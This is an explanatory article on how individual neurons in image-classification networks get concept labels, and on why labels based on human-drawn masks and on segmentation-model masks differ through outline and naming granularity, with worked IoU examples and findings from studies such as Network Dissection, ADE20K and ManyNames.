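# Why human and automatic labels for the same neuron in a vision model differ

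## How a neuron in a vision model is given a label

A neural network for images passes a grid of pixels through a series of layers, and the last layer gives an answer, such as the name of an object or the type of place in a photograph. Each layer contains many neurons. A neuron responds to an image with a number, called its activation, which is high for some images and low or zero for others. Training determines what each neuron responds to, without an engineer choosing it. Even so, some neurons come to respond to things people have words for. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a table-lamp detector in a network that classifies places and a bicycle-wheel detector in a network that classifies objects.

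Labelling a neuron means giving it a word, a phrase or a short logical formula that describes what activates it. Labels help researchers inspect and repair a network. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) used labels to find neurons that respond to human faces, even in networks trained on images with blurred faces. They also used labels to find and delete neurons that respond to text in images, in a classifier that such text had misled.

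The words in a neuron's label come from outside the network. Labelling requires a collection of images, a source of words, and a judgement about which words fit which images. People or another model can make that judgement, and they often choose different words for the same neuron.

### Units, images and words

"Neuron" is a loose term in this literature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that computes a single number from an input. A unit can be a single neuron or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express one layer's activations as separate components that researchers hope will be easier to interpret. The most common unit in work on image models is the channel of a convolutional network. A channel slides one small filter across the previous layer's output and produces a grid of numbers, called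 the activation map, with high values where the input matches the filter's pattern. Methods that need one number per image usually average the map.

Labelling single units makes sense only if they match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units do. Bau and colleagues tested this on a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that classifies places. They replaced each of the 256 units, or channels, in its last convolutional layer with a random mixture of all 256. The mixing was a rotation, which loses no information, so the network could still classify exactly as well as before. However, the mixed channels together detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the originals. Channels are therefore reasonable to label, though a particular channel may still not have a one-word meaning.

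The probing dataset is the set of images that a researcher shows the network to see when a unit activates. It need not be the data the network was trained on. The concept set is the list of words that a unit's label can come from. A mask is the set of pixels in an image that belong to one concept in the set. For example, the mask for "water" in a photograph of a lake covers the lake but not the shore.

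Bau and colleagues built a collection called Broden for this purpose by merging five existing datasets of labelled images. It covers scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. One pixel can belong to several masks, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. Annotators supplied most of the labels, but Bau and colleagues generated the colour label for every pixel from a list of eleven common colour names.

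### From masks to a word

Network Dissection compares activation maps with masks, and later mask-based methods keep its outline. For one channel the procedure runs as follows.

1. Show the network every image in the probing dataset and record the channel's activation map for each.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the masks. A late layer may return only 7 by 7 values for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Bilinear interpolation fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest values.
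3. Choose a range of activations and turn the map into a yes-or-no map: 1 where the activation lies in the range, 0 elsewhere. Bau and colleagues keep only the top of the scale. For each channel they set a threshold that just 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
4. Measure how far the pixels marked 1 overlap with the masks of each concept in the concept set.
5. Give the channel the name of the concept with the greatest overlap.

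Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap by dividing the number of pixels that the activations and the concept share by the number of pixels in either.

$$\mathrm{IoU}(k,c)=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of active pixels of unit $k$ in image $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the mask of concept $c$ in that image, and the bars denote the number of pixels. Suppose a unit activates on 100 pixels, the mask for "dog" covers 150, and 50 pixels lie in both. The union has 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 pixels, so the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25. The IoU would be 1 if the two regions were identical.

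The intersections and the unions are each summed over the whole dataset before one is divided by the other. If a second image contains a dog of 300 pixels and the unit does not activate on it, the IoU drops to 50/500 = 0.1. A concept's score therefore falls wherever the concept appears without activating the unit. Bau and colleagues leave out images that have no label in the concept's category, so a photograph nobody annotated for texture does not affect a texture's score.

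Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector of a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. IoU scores can seem low to a newcomer, partly because the threshold in step 3 leaves few pixels active. If a channel's active pixels make up 0.5% of the dataset and a concept covers 5% of it, the IoU is only 0.1 even when all the active pixels fall inside the concept. The 0.04 cut-off is a convention, and changing it affects how many channels pass but not how networks rank against one another. If a channel passes for several concepts, Bau and colleagues label it with the top-ranked one. The top scores can be close, so a modest change in the masks can change the label to a related word.

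The five steps do not depend on who drew the masks. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, cite a 2020 version of Network Dissection in which a segmentation model, a network that divides an image into regions and names them, replaced the annotators. That model could name only the concepts it was trained on. La Rosa and Gilpin removed this limit with open-vocabulary segmentation, which names regions using any word list the user supplies. The user may split the list into subsets, such as whole objects, parts and colours. For each subset, the segmentation model (CAT-Seg in their main experiments) assigns every pixel its most likely word, and the program then makes one mask per word. Because a pixel gets only one name per subset, several subsets are needed to give it multiple names, as Broden allows.

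The algorithm computes a human-mask label from masks that people drew and named, and a model-mask label from masks that a segmentation model drew and named.

### From a word to a formula

A single word often describes a unit badly. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) show a channel that Network Dissection labels "bullring", although it activates on most kinds of sports fields except football fields. They propose compositional explanations, labels that join several concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". OR merges two masks, AND keeps only the pixels that lie in both, and AND NOT removes the pixels of the second mask from the first. The mask for the whole formula is then scored with the same IoU as before. For the bullring channel, the IoU rose from 0.05 with one concept to 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten.

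Finding the best formula is harder than finding the best word because there are many more formulas to check. With $N$ concepts and three connectives, there are $9N(N-1)(N-2)$ formulas that combine three different concepts. For the 1,105 concepts in Mu and Andreas's image experiments, that is about 12 billion formulas, and each would have to be compared across the probing dataset. They instead used beam search, which follows up only the most promising candidates. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then adds further concepts to each of the ten with each connective, scores the results, and again keeps the ten best, repeating this step until the formulas reach the maximum length.

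Mu and Andreas mostly let formulas grow to ten concepts. Later work commonly stops at three, and La Rosa and Gilpin use that limit with a beam of five candidates. A limit is necessary because allowing longer formulas can never lower the best score, since every shorter formula remains available. Across Mu and Andreas's channels, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that adding terms can artificially inflate the score.

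Beam search can also miss the best formula, since a concept that scores poorly alone may belong to a strong combination. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that always finds the best formula under the usual restrictions on its form. When concepts overlapped, 10 to 40% of the explanations from beam search were suboptimal. Some published labels therefore come from an incomplete search, whatever the quality of the masks.

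### Five ranges of activation

Network Dissection and Mu and Andreas's method both use only a unit's highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues extended the procedure to the rest. They collect all of a unit's non-zero activations over the probing dataset and group them with K-Means, an algorithm that divides values into a chosen number of groups so that each value lies near its group's average. The lowest and highest values in each group define an activation range. They use five groups and run the search from the previous section once for each range, so each unit gets five formulas. They chose five because a larger number gave almost the same labels spread over more groups, with lower scores on average.

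To make five searches per unit fast enough, the program uses the sizes and outlines of the masks to estimate the highest IoU each candidate formula could reach, and it skips candidates that cannot have the highest IoU. On 100 randomly chosen units, using the usual top range, it computed the true IoU of 129 formulas per unit on average, compared with nearly 40,000 for the plain beam search. The time per unit fell from more than an hour to less than two minutes.

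Labels in the highest activation range tend to name specific objects. In the lowest range, formulas such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey" recur from unit to unit, and La Rosa and colleagues obtained the same kind of formula from networks that had never been trained. They conclude that these are default labels, which the algorithm assigns when the activations match no particular concept. In ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, 93% of 128 sampled units had a default label in the lowest range, and none had one in the two highest ranges. We learn almost nothing about a unit when two methods disagree about a default label, so disagreements in the highest range deserve more attention.

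### Descriptions in free text

Methods that use masks can only label a neuron with concepts that a person or model has outlined. A second family of methods doesn't use masks. Hernandez and colleagues first collected descriptions from people. For each unit, they selected the 15 images that activated it most, highlighted the active regions, and had three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each describe what the regions had in common. This produced about 60,000 descriptions for about 20,000 units from seven networks. The descriptions also served as the reference for scoring automatic ones.

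The automatic system that Hernandez and colleagues trained on these texts is called MILAN. Given the set $E$ of a unit's highlighted regions, it looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d).$$

The term $p(d\mid E)$ estimates how likely a person would be to describe these regions with $d$, and $p(d)$ estimates how likely a person would be to use $d$ for any unit. Subtracting the second term penalises stock phrases, and $\lambda$, which Hernandez and colleagues set to 0.2, controls the size of the penalty. In practice, a captioning model first produces 50 likely candidate descriptions, and the formula ranks them.

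*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) dispensed with the human descriptions too. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings (lists of numbers). CLIP-Dissect computes an embedding for every probing image and every word in a list, then multiplies each image's embedding by each word's to score how well the word fits the image. It also records the unit's average activation on each image. The label is the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's activations. The results depend heavily on how this match is measured. Plain cosine similarity did poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit, so Oikarinen and Weng chose a measure related to MILAN's.

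CLIP-Dissect usually used a list of the 20,000 most common English words, and it took four minutes to label all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18. But it averages the activation map, which discards the position of the activations. If dogs and leashes always appeared in the same photographs, CLIP-Dissect would have little information to distinguish a dog unit from a leash unit, whereas a comparison with masks could separate them.

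Free-text methods from 2025 and 2026 rely more on large general-purpose models. Describe-and-Dissect (2025) runs a captioning model on the parts of images that most activate the neuron, then uses a language model to condense the captions into one label. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) works in a loop. A language model proposes a concept based on the scores of earlier proposals, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's mean activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, a final round tries a more general term. For one neuron initially labeled "pool table", the loop found that pictures of weightlifting activated it more strongly.

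Methods that look only at strongly activating images have a known weakness: they may label a unit that responds to cartons "cat" if the cartons in the dataset tend to have cats in them. To correct this, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, pair each activating image with the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below its average, perhaps a cat without a carton. They get candidate labels by showing both sets to a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, and asking what the activating set contains that the other lacks. To choose among the candidates, they subtract from each activating image's embedding some of what it shares with its counterpart, then use CLIP-style matching. They applied the method to sparse-autoencoder features as well as to channels.

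Mask-based methods are still useful. La Rosa and Gilpin regard the two families as complementary because only masks let a researcher check whether a unit activates where the concept appears in the image.

### Four sources of a label

| Source | What people or models contribute | Result | Later comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human masks | People outline and name regions in the probing images; an algorithm finds the best overlap | Human-mask label | With the model-mask label of the same unit |
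| Model masks | A segmentation model outlines and names the regions; the same algorithm finds the best overlap | Model-mask label | With the human-mask label of the same unit |
| Human text | A person looks at images or regions that activate the unit and writes what they share | Human-written description | With automatic descriptions |
| Model text | A model writes a description or picks a phrase from a list | Automatic description | With human-written descriptions and with people's ratings |

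Comparing labels based on human masks with labels based on model masks is more controlled than comparing free-text labels written by people and models. In the first comparison, the network, probing dataset, algorithm and word list can all stay the same, so any difference in the labels comes from the masks. In the second, people and models may see different images for the same unit, and each can choose words the other would never use.

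A "human" label can also come from two different kinds of work. For a human-mask label, annotators outlined things in photographs without knowing about any unit, and an algorithm later matched their outlines to the unit. For a human-written description, a person looked at what activates the unit and judged it directly. These two kinds of label can differ even when no model made the masks or text. For one AlexNet channel, Bau and colleagues report that their algorithm, using Broden's masks, assigned the label "crosswalk", while a person had called the same channel "horizontal lines".

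## Segmentation granularity: which pixels count as the concept

Every mask behind a human-mask or model-mask label has an outline and a name, and people and models can disagree about either. Segmentation granularity is how finely they divide an image into regions. For example, they might mark a parked car as one region or mark its wheels, doors and windows separately. Granularity is different from how specific the names are. Two annotators can agree on what "car" and "wheel" mean and still mark different pixels because only one of them outlines the wheels.

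### A wheel detector with the label "car"

Suppose a unit responds to car wheels and is active on 100 pixels of one photograph. The mask for "wheel" has 120 pixels, 80 of which are among the unit's active pixels, so the union has 140 pixels and the IoU is 80/140 = 0.57. The mask for the whole car has 1,000 pixels and includes 95 of the active pixels, so its IoU is 95/1,005 = 0.09, much lower than the IoU for "wheel".

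If nobody drew the wheels, "wheel" has no mask and cannot be chosen, although it is the correct label. "Car" may be the best remaining candidate, and since its score is above the 0.04 cut-off that Bau and colleagues use, the unit would count as a car detector. A region of 100 pixels can never have an IoU above 100/1,000 = 0.1 with a region of 1,000 pixels, even if it lies entirely inside the larger one. We should therefore expect an IoU of 0.09 with a whole object both from a unit that detects one of its parts very well and from a unit that detects the whole object badly, so the low score is not enough to identify the error.

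Partial annotation can have the same effect. Suppose the annotator outlined every car in ten photographs like this one but drew the wheels in only one. In each of the other nine, the unit's 100 active pixels enlarge the union for "wheel" and add nothing to the intersection. The IoU for "wheel" falls to 80/1,040 = 0.08, while "car" stays at 0.09 and now has the higher score. Bau and colleagues' rule of skipping images with no label in the concept's category helps only if those nine pictures have no part labels at all. If each had even one outlined car door, all nine would still be counted.

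Real annotations cover parts unevenly. ADE20K, a collection of photographed scenes that supplied part of Broden, labels parts of parts, such as the rim of a car's wheel. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) reports that the annotator outlined parts exhaustively in the 2,000 validation images but not in the 20,210 training images. La Rosa and Gilpin use the validation images, but their main comparison includes only the 150 classes, out of 3,169, that cover the most pixels. Parts cover about 10% of the pixels, so this selection favours walls, sky and whole objects. The experiment may therefore have no mask for a part that the annotator outlined.

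### One name per pixel, or several

The wheel and car masks above overlap, as Broden's masks can. Many segmentations instead give each pixel only one label. The 120 wheel pixels then don't count as car, so the car mask shrinks to 880 pixels and shares only 15 with the wheel unit. The car label's IoU with the unit drops from 0.09 to 15/965 = 0.02.

That doesn't lower the wheel unit's IoU, but it lowers the IoU of a unit that responds to whole cars. If such a unit is active on exactly the car's 1,000 pixels, its IoU with the reduced mask is 0.88, and the formula "car OR wheel" raises it to 1. The OR only puts back pixels that the segmentation had removed from the car, so it doesn't show that the unit detects two things.

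Human annotations often start out as overlapping layers and are later reduced to one name per pixel. ADE20K's annotator outlined objects even where other objects hid them, so the outlines overlap. Zhou and colleagues resolved the overlaps by sorting the objects by depth. They put sky and walls at the back, and put an object in front of another if its outline lay wholly inside the other's. Where two outlines overlapped only partly, they put the one with more corner points inside the shared area in front. A pixel's name can therefore depend on how finely the annotator traced an edge.

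La Rosa and Gilpin's model masks also assign wheel pixels to "wheel" instead of "car" unless the user puts parts in a separate list.

### Coarse activation maps

The unit's activation map has a granularity too. In a late layer's 7 by 7 map, each value corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 image pixels, and interpolation cannot add the missing detail. A unit may respond to something much smaller than one square and still appear active over a broad patch.

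Suppose the wheel unit's activation spreads over 400 pixels instead of 100, covering the whole wheel and 350 of the car's pixels. "Wheel" now scores 120/400 = 0.30 and "car" scores 350/1,050 = 0.33, so the label changes to "car" even though the wheel and car masks haven't changed.

The enlarged map is the same whether people or a model drew the masks, so it cannot by itself make the two labels differ. But it can bring the scores of a part and its whole so close that a small difference in the masks changes which one wins. If a segmentation model draws the wheel too large, with 150 pixels that all fall inside the active patch, "wheel" scores 150/400 = 0.38 and wins again, so the less accurate outline leads to the better label.

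### How a segmentation model finds its regions

Open-vocabulary segmenters come in two main designs, and they differ in whether the word list can influence the outlines.

A two-stage segmenter draws regions first and names them afterwards. *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a network called MaskFormer to propose regions. For each proposal, it crops the image, blanks out everything outside the region and uses CLIP to compare the result with every word in the list. Proposals may overlap, so a last step merges them. *A Simple Baseline for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Pre-trained Vision-language Model* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this by combining, for each pixel, the probability that it belongs to a region with the probability that the region has a given name.

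In this design, a part can't get a mask unless the first stage proposes it, whatever words the user supplies. The first stage learns what counts as an object from the classes in its training data. Liang and colleagues point out that a model trained only on the class "person" is unlikely to divide a person into face, hands and body. Adding "hand" to the word list gives the second stage another possible label but doesn't change which regions the first stage proposes.

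An end-to-end segmenter uses the words before the regions are final. La Rosa and Gilpin's main choice, *CAT-Seg* (Cho, Shin and colleagues, 2023), lays a grid over the image and uses CLIP to score how well every word fits every position. The scores for each word serve as a rough mask. The network refines each mask using neighbouring positions, then compares the words with one another at each position. In one of the paper's examples, the refined mask for "chair" leaves out a sofa because "sofa" is also in the list. Adding a word to the list can therefore change the outlines of the other words' masks. The grid has only 24 by 24 positions at first, and later layers enlarge it using finer image features, so CAT-Seg's masks also begin as coarse patches.

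La Rosa and Gilpin prefer end-to-end models because these adapt more easily to whole objects or to parts. The evidence for that is suggestive but mixed. Cho and colleagues report results on a dataset that marks hair, hats, trousers and other regions of clothed people. They use mean IoU, which measures the overlap between the model's masks and human masks, averaged over the classes. The large version of CAT-Seg, an end-to-end model, scored 32.5%, while Liang and colleagues' two-stage model scored 6.2%. But SAN, which is also end-to-end, scored only 9.3%, so putting the words in early does not guarantee good masks for parts.

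Naming regions can be a larger source of error than outlining them. On ADE20K's 150 classes, Liang and colleagues first gave an unmodified CLIP the human outlines and used it only to name the regions, which produced a mean IoU of 20.1%. They then kept MaskFormer's own outlines and gave each region the name of the human-drawn object it overlapped most, which produced 66.5%. Naming errors therefore lowered the score far more than outlining errors, which still reduced it by about a third on their own. The test used large classes, so it is little evidence of how well MaskFormer would outline wheels or hands.

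### Five segmentation models on the same units

La Rosa and Gilpin repeated their main experiment with five segmentation models to find out how much the choice of model affects neuron labels. The units were 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 that classifies places. They changed only the source of the masks and kept the same images, word list and search for formulas. The table gives the labels' average IoU in the lowest and highest activation ranges, and their coverage in the lowest range, which is the share of the unit's active pixels that fall inside the label's mask.

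| Source of masks | IoU, lowest range | Coverage, lowest range | IoU, highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (ADE20K) | 0.219 | 0.352 | 0.070 |
| MasQCLIP | 0.112 | 0.137 | 0.075 |
| SCAN | 0.202 | 0.302 | 0.082 |
| SED | 0.206 | 0.313 | 0.081 |
| CAT-Seg | 0.212 | 0.327 | 0.079 |
| OpenSeed | 0.226 | 0.372 | 0.064 |

In the lowest range, MasQCLIP scores 0.112, while the other four models score between 0.202 and 0.226. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the gap to a "background" class, which only MasQCLIP includes by default. The default labels of the lowest range rely on large, common regions, which lose every pixel that MasQCLIP assigns to "background". The coverage figures fit this explanation. MasQCLIP's labels cover less than half as much of the activation as the other models' labels do. About the same share of each label's mask is active in all five models, so MasQCLIP's masks are smaller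 but no less accurate.

The effect depends on the images and the word list. When La Rosa and Gilpin probed 50 units with Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, MasQCLIP scored 0.306 in the lowest range and the other four scored between 0.309 and 0.316.

In the more informative highest range, the models' averages run from 0.064 for OpenSeed to 0.082 for SCAN, and La Rosa and Gilpin regard the results as comparable. The standard deviations are about 0.04, but they measure how much individual units differ. An average over 512 units is much more precise, so OpenSeed's lower score probably reflects a real but small difference. La Rosa and Gilpin link it to the model's training. OpenSeed shares its training images and underlying image network with the closed-vocabulary segmenter they also tested, which scored 0.065. They suspect that both models find the same regions, though the models may name them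 at different levels of detail.

A finer word list showed clearer differences between the segmenters. For a network that classifies bird species, La Rosa and Gilpin used a list that included parts such as wings and bills. The average IoU in the highest range ran from 0.042 for OpenSeed to 0.077 for CAT-Seg. The size of this gap is more informative than the ranking, because they had refined the list with CAT-Seg, which gave that segmenter an advantage.

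The human masks score lower in the highest range than those of every model except OpenSeed. IoU measures how well a mask fits the unit's activation map, which is coarse, so a lower score doesn't mean that people draw worse masks than the models. Rounded, slightly oversized masks might fit the map better than exact ones, as in the wheel example, but we can't tell from these averages whether that is the reason. Two segmenters can also reach the same average while giving many individual units different labels.

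### How consistently people draw

Human masks are the usual standard for judging a model's masks, so it matters how consistently a person labels the same image. A single expert annotated ADE20K. Six months later, Zhou and colleagues had the same expert reannotate 61 randomly chosen validation images, and 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. For comparison, always guessing the most frequent label at each pixel position gets 20.9% of an image's pixels right.

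They sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

| Kind of disagreement | Mean share of pixels | Median share of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing: a different outline for the same thing | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| Naming: a different word for the same region | 6.0% | 0.3% |
| Number of objects: something outlined in only one round | 5.9% | 2.6% |

The three kinds of difference have similar means but different medians. In a typical image the annotator changed almost no names, but a few images with large renamed regions raise the average. In one of them, the same ground was labeled "snow" in one round and "ground" in the other. Differences in drawing are spread much more evenly across the images. They often come from buildings and trees, whose edges an annotator can trace with more or less precision.

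The same drawing error lowers IoU more for concepts that cover few pixels. If an annotator outlines a wheel as a square of 10 by 10 pixels and later draws it one pixel wider on every side, the two masks have an IoU of 100/144 = 0.69. The same change to a car of 100 by 100 pixels leaves an IoU of 0.96. Large regions dominate pixel agreement over a whole image, so it overstates how reliable the masks for parts are.

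Agreement between different people was much lower. Two outside annotators with labelling experience each worked on 20 of the images, and their labels differed from the expert's on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels. For the better of the two, differences in drawing accounted for 7.9% of the pixels, not much more than when the expert repeated the work. Differences in naming accounted for 14.9%, and missing objects for 35.8%. The outside annotators marked an average of 16 regions per image, compared with the expert's 29. People drew the same object in similar ways but disagreed widely about how many objects to draw. The disagreement about how many to draw matters more for a unit's label, because a slightly wrong outline lowers a concept's score, whereas a missing outline can prevent the concept from being chosen.

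The 82.4% is a favourable baseline because it comes from one careful person following their own conventions and using a dictionary of names they had built up themselves. It isn't directly comparable with the 37.9% that CAT-Seg scores on ADE20K's 150 classes, because mean IoU gives a rare class as much weight as a common one such as sky. Cho and colleagues themselves question how reliable such scores are, since the human masks behind them are ambiguous in places. A model loses points if it traces a tree more loosely than the annotator did, but the annotator might also lose points if they traced the same tree again.

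## Naming granularity: what the region is called

Naming granularity is how specific a region's name is. Two annotators can trace the same outline around a dog, but one may name it "dog" and the other "beagle". This choice affects a unit's label because the mask-based algorithm compares only pixels, not the meanings of words. If an annotator gives each region one name and writes "beagle" for half the dogs in the probing dataset, the mask for "dog" leaves out those dogs. A unit that responds to every dog then has an IoU of about 0.5 with "dog", even though all the outlines are correct.

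Two labels describe a unit differently only if one word covers an object that the other doesn't. For example, the unit should activate on a horse if "animal" is the right label, but not if "cat" is. If two people use different words for exactly the same objects, they disagree only about wording, and no photograph can show that one label fits the unit better.

### Synonyms, hypernyms, siblings and aspects

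Synonyms are usually harmless. If one method labels a unit "couch" and another labels it "sofa", they agree about the unit. "Cushion" and "pillow", a pair that La Rosa and Gilpin found among the differences between human-mask and model-mask labels, are harder to judge. Many people would use either word for the square object on a sofa, but few would call the one at the head of a bed a cushion. Suppose a unit activates on both objects. If the annotators wrote "cushion" everywhere and the model wrote "pillow" everywhere, the labels differ only in wording. But if the model used "pillow" only on beds, its label falsely implies that the unit doesn't activate on the ones on sofas. Telling these cases apart requires checking which pixels the annotators and the model labeled with each word, because dictionary definitions don't show this.

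Rewording a name can change its embedding, and therefore a model's masks, even when the meaning stays the same to a person. La Rosa and Gilpin found that adding "bird's" to the names of parts improved the masks while they were preparing a word list for photographs of birds. A person would outline the same pixels for "wing" and "bird's wing" in those photographs.

A hypernym is a more general word that covers a given word, as "animal" covers "cat". Suppose the probing dataset contains 50 cats and 50 dogs of equal size, and a unit activates on all the cats and nothing else. "Cat" has an IoU of 1 and "animal" has an IoU of 0.5. Without the dogs, both would have an IoU of 1, so we could no longer tell from the dataset which label is right, even though the two describe the unit differently.

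"Animal" and "cat" cause more trouble when a segmentation model must pick one name per pixel from a list that contains both. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that either name is correct for a cat, so the choice depends on biases from the model's training. Suppose the model labels 35 of the 50 cats "cat" and the other 15 "animal", and labels all the dogs "animal" because "dog" isn't in the list. The mask for "animal" then covers 65 of the 100 animals. A unit that responds to every animal has an IoU of only 0.65 with "animal", its correct label, and the cat unit's IoU with "cat" drops to 0.7. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore advise users to put general and specific names in separate lists.

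Sibling categories are names at the same level that exclude one another, such as "cat" and "dog". In one of La Rosa and Gilpin's examples, human masks gave a unit the label "cdplayer" and model masks gave it "videoplayer". La Rosa and Gilpin think both labels probably refer to a generic media player, although the labels contradict each other if read literally. If the annotator and the model applied these labels to the same devices, they disagree about what the devices are, not about how the unit behaves. We would interpret "cat" and "dog" labels differently, because people and models seldom confuse the two, and the masks would mostly cover different animals.

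Some names describe different aspects of one object. Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda (2020), in *Object Naming in Language and Vision*, call this cross-classification and give the example of "cake" and "dessert". Ice cream is a dessert but not a cake, and a slice of cake at breakfast is hardly a dessert. A researcher can therefore compare the two labels for a unit by testing it with photographs of ice cream and of cake on a breakfast table. If the probing dataset has neither, both labels may fit equally well. Ranking names from general to specific doesn't help to choose between them, because "dessert" is neither broader nor narrower than "cake".

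### Mugs and cups

Suppose a unit activates on 100 drinking vessels and nothing else. All are the same size, so we can count objects instead of pixels. Annotators label 60 of them "mug" and 40 "cup". A segmentation model produces the same outlines but labels 30 "mug" and 70 "cup". Neither label appears elsewhere in the dataset.

| Source of names | IoU, "mug" | IoU, "cup" | IoU, "mug OR cup" |
|---|---|---|---|
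| Annotators | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Model | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

With one-word labels, the human-mask label is "mug" and the model-mask label is "cup". The unit and the outlines are the same in both rows. The label changed because the model gave 30 of the objects a different name.

Compositional explanations can hide the disagreement, because the formula "mug OR cup" scores 1.0 with either set of names. But this formula uses two of the three concepts that La Rosa and Gilpin permit, which leaves only one for anything else the unit responds to. Suppose it also activates on 60 kettles and 50 bowls, for a total of 210 objects. With the annotators' names, the best formula of three concepts is "mug OR kettle OR bowl", which covers 170 objects and scores 0.81. With the model's names, it is "cup OR kettle OR bowl", which covers 180 and scores 0.86. The two labels differ again, and each leaves out some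 of the drinking vessels. If the annotators and the model had both used the same word for all 100 vessels, the best formula would have been the same for both and scored 1.0.

The annotators may have used "mug" and "cup" for the same kind of object, so the OR in "mug OR cup", like the one in "car OR wheel", doesn't show that the unit detects two kinds.

### Why people choose the names they do

An object belongs to many categories at once. A young beagle can correctly be called a beagle, a dog, a puppy, a pet or an animal, but people strongly prefer some of these names to others.

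Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argued that most people prefer to name objects at a middle level, which they called the basic level. "Chair" is a basic-level name, "furniture" is above it and "kitchen chair" is below it. Chairs share many attributes with one another and few with tables or lamps, so calling something a chair conveys a lot about it. Pieces of furniture have few attributes in common. Kitchen chairs have many, but they share most of them with other chairs, so the narrower name adds little. In their experiments, the basic level was also the most general level at which objects have similar shapes and people handle them with similar movements.

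In an experiment to see which names people use, students wrote the name of the object under each of a set of colour photographs, drawn from 54 pictures in nine groups such as tools, vehicles and birds. Some students saw one picture from each group, so "tool" would have been enough to identify a hammer. Others saw one picture of each basic-level object, such as a hammer. A third set saw all 54, so only a name such as "claw hammer" would have distinguished each picture from the rest. Ten students named each picture under each condition. Of the about 540 names per condition, 532, 533 and 530 were at the basic level.

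The students knew other words they could have used. In a second test, others from the same classes made no errors when judging the general names and matched most of the specific names to the right pictures, with mistakes mainly on trees and fish. The students also didn't simply pick the most common word. In 9 of the 15 cases that Rosch and colleagues could check, the general name was more frequent in written English than the basic-level one, but the students hardly ever used it.

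Rosch and colleagues had expected "maple", "trout" and "eagle" to be basic-level names, but found that the basic level for living things was one step higher, at "tree", "fish" and "bird". This is a problem for anyone labelling a network that distinguishes bird species, because most people naturally say "bird" when a more specific name may describe a unit much better. In a survey by La Rosa and Gilpin, participants were reluctant to mark down "bird" as too general even when the active regions showed only a head or a wing.

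The preferred level also varies between members of the same category. Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn (1984) called the level at which people first identify an object its entry level. This is often the basic level, but Silberer and colleagues' review of this research explains that unusual members tend to get more specific names. For example, people call a sparrow a "bird" but a penguin a "penguin". If annotators do the same and give each region one name, the mask for "bird" leaves out penguins. A unit that responds to all birds would then appear to activate on objects outside its category.

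Silberer and colleagues collected a much larger set of names, called ManyNames, to measure how much people vary in naming objects. They chose 25,315 objects in everyday photographs and marked each with a red box. The objects came from seven domains, including animals and plants, food, clothing and vehicles. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave the first name that came to mind. Each object received an average of 35.3 responses and 5.7 different names, and about 90% of the objects got more than one name.

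In one photograph, 53% of the workers called the object "cake", 19% "food", 8% "bread", 6% "burger" and 6% "dessert", and the rest wrote "snacks", "muffin" or "pastry". At these rates, two randomly chosen people would give the object the same name about a third of the time. If annotators named a whole dataset of such objects in the same proportions, a unit that responded to all of them would have an IoU of at most 0.53 with any single word, and at most 0.80 with the best three words together. Silberer and colleagues found high agreement on average, so this example shows more variation than is typical.

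The near-unanimity in Rosch and colleagues' experiment is compatible with this variety because they counted names by level and chose objects that five judges had all placed in the same general category. They also excluded food, because it cuts across other categories, and so left out objects such as cake, which people may also call "dessert" or "snack". The type of picture matters too, since 83% of people wrote "cake" for a simple drawing of a cake in an earlier collection, compared with 53% for the photograph.

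Some of the variety in ManyNames arises because workers sometimes disagreed about which object the red box marked. Silberer, Zarrieß and colleagues found this in *Humans Meet Models on Object Naming* when they had people check the responses. The average of 5.7 names predates this check, so it overstates how many valid names an object has. *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023) likewise attributes most of the inadequate names to confusion about the object. Real differences remained after the check, and their number varied greatly between domains.

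People can even give different names to two animals of the same kind. The Cognitive Science Society's *What makes a duck a duck?* shows two ducks from ManyNames. More people called the first one "bird" than "duck", and the reverse was true for the second, so we can't predict the human name from the category alone. An annotator who writes whatever name comes to mind could put these two ducks into different masks.

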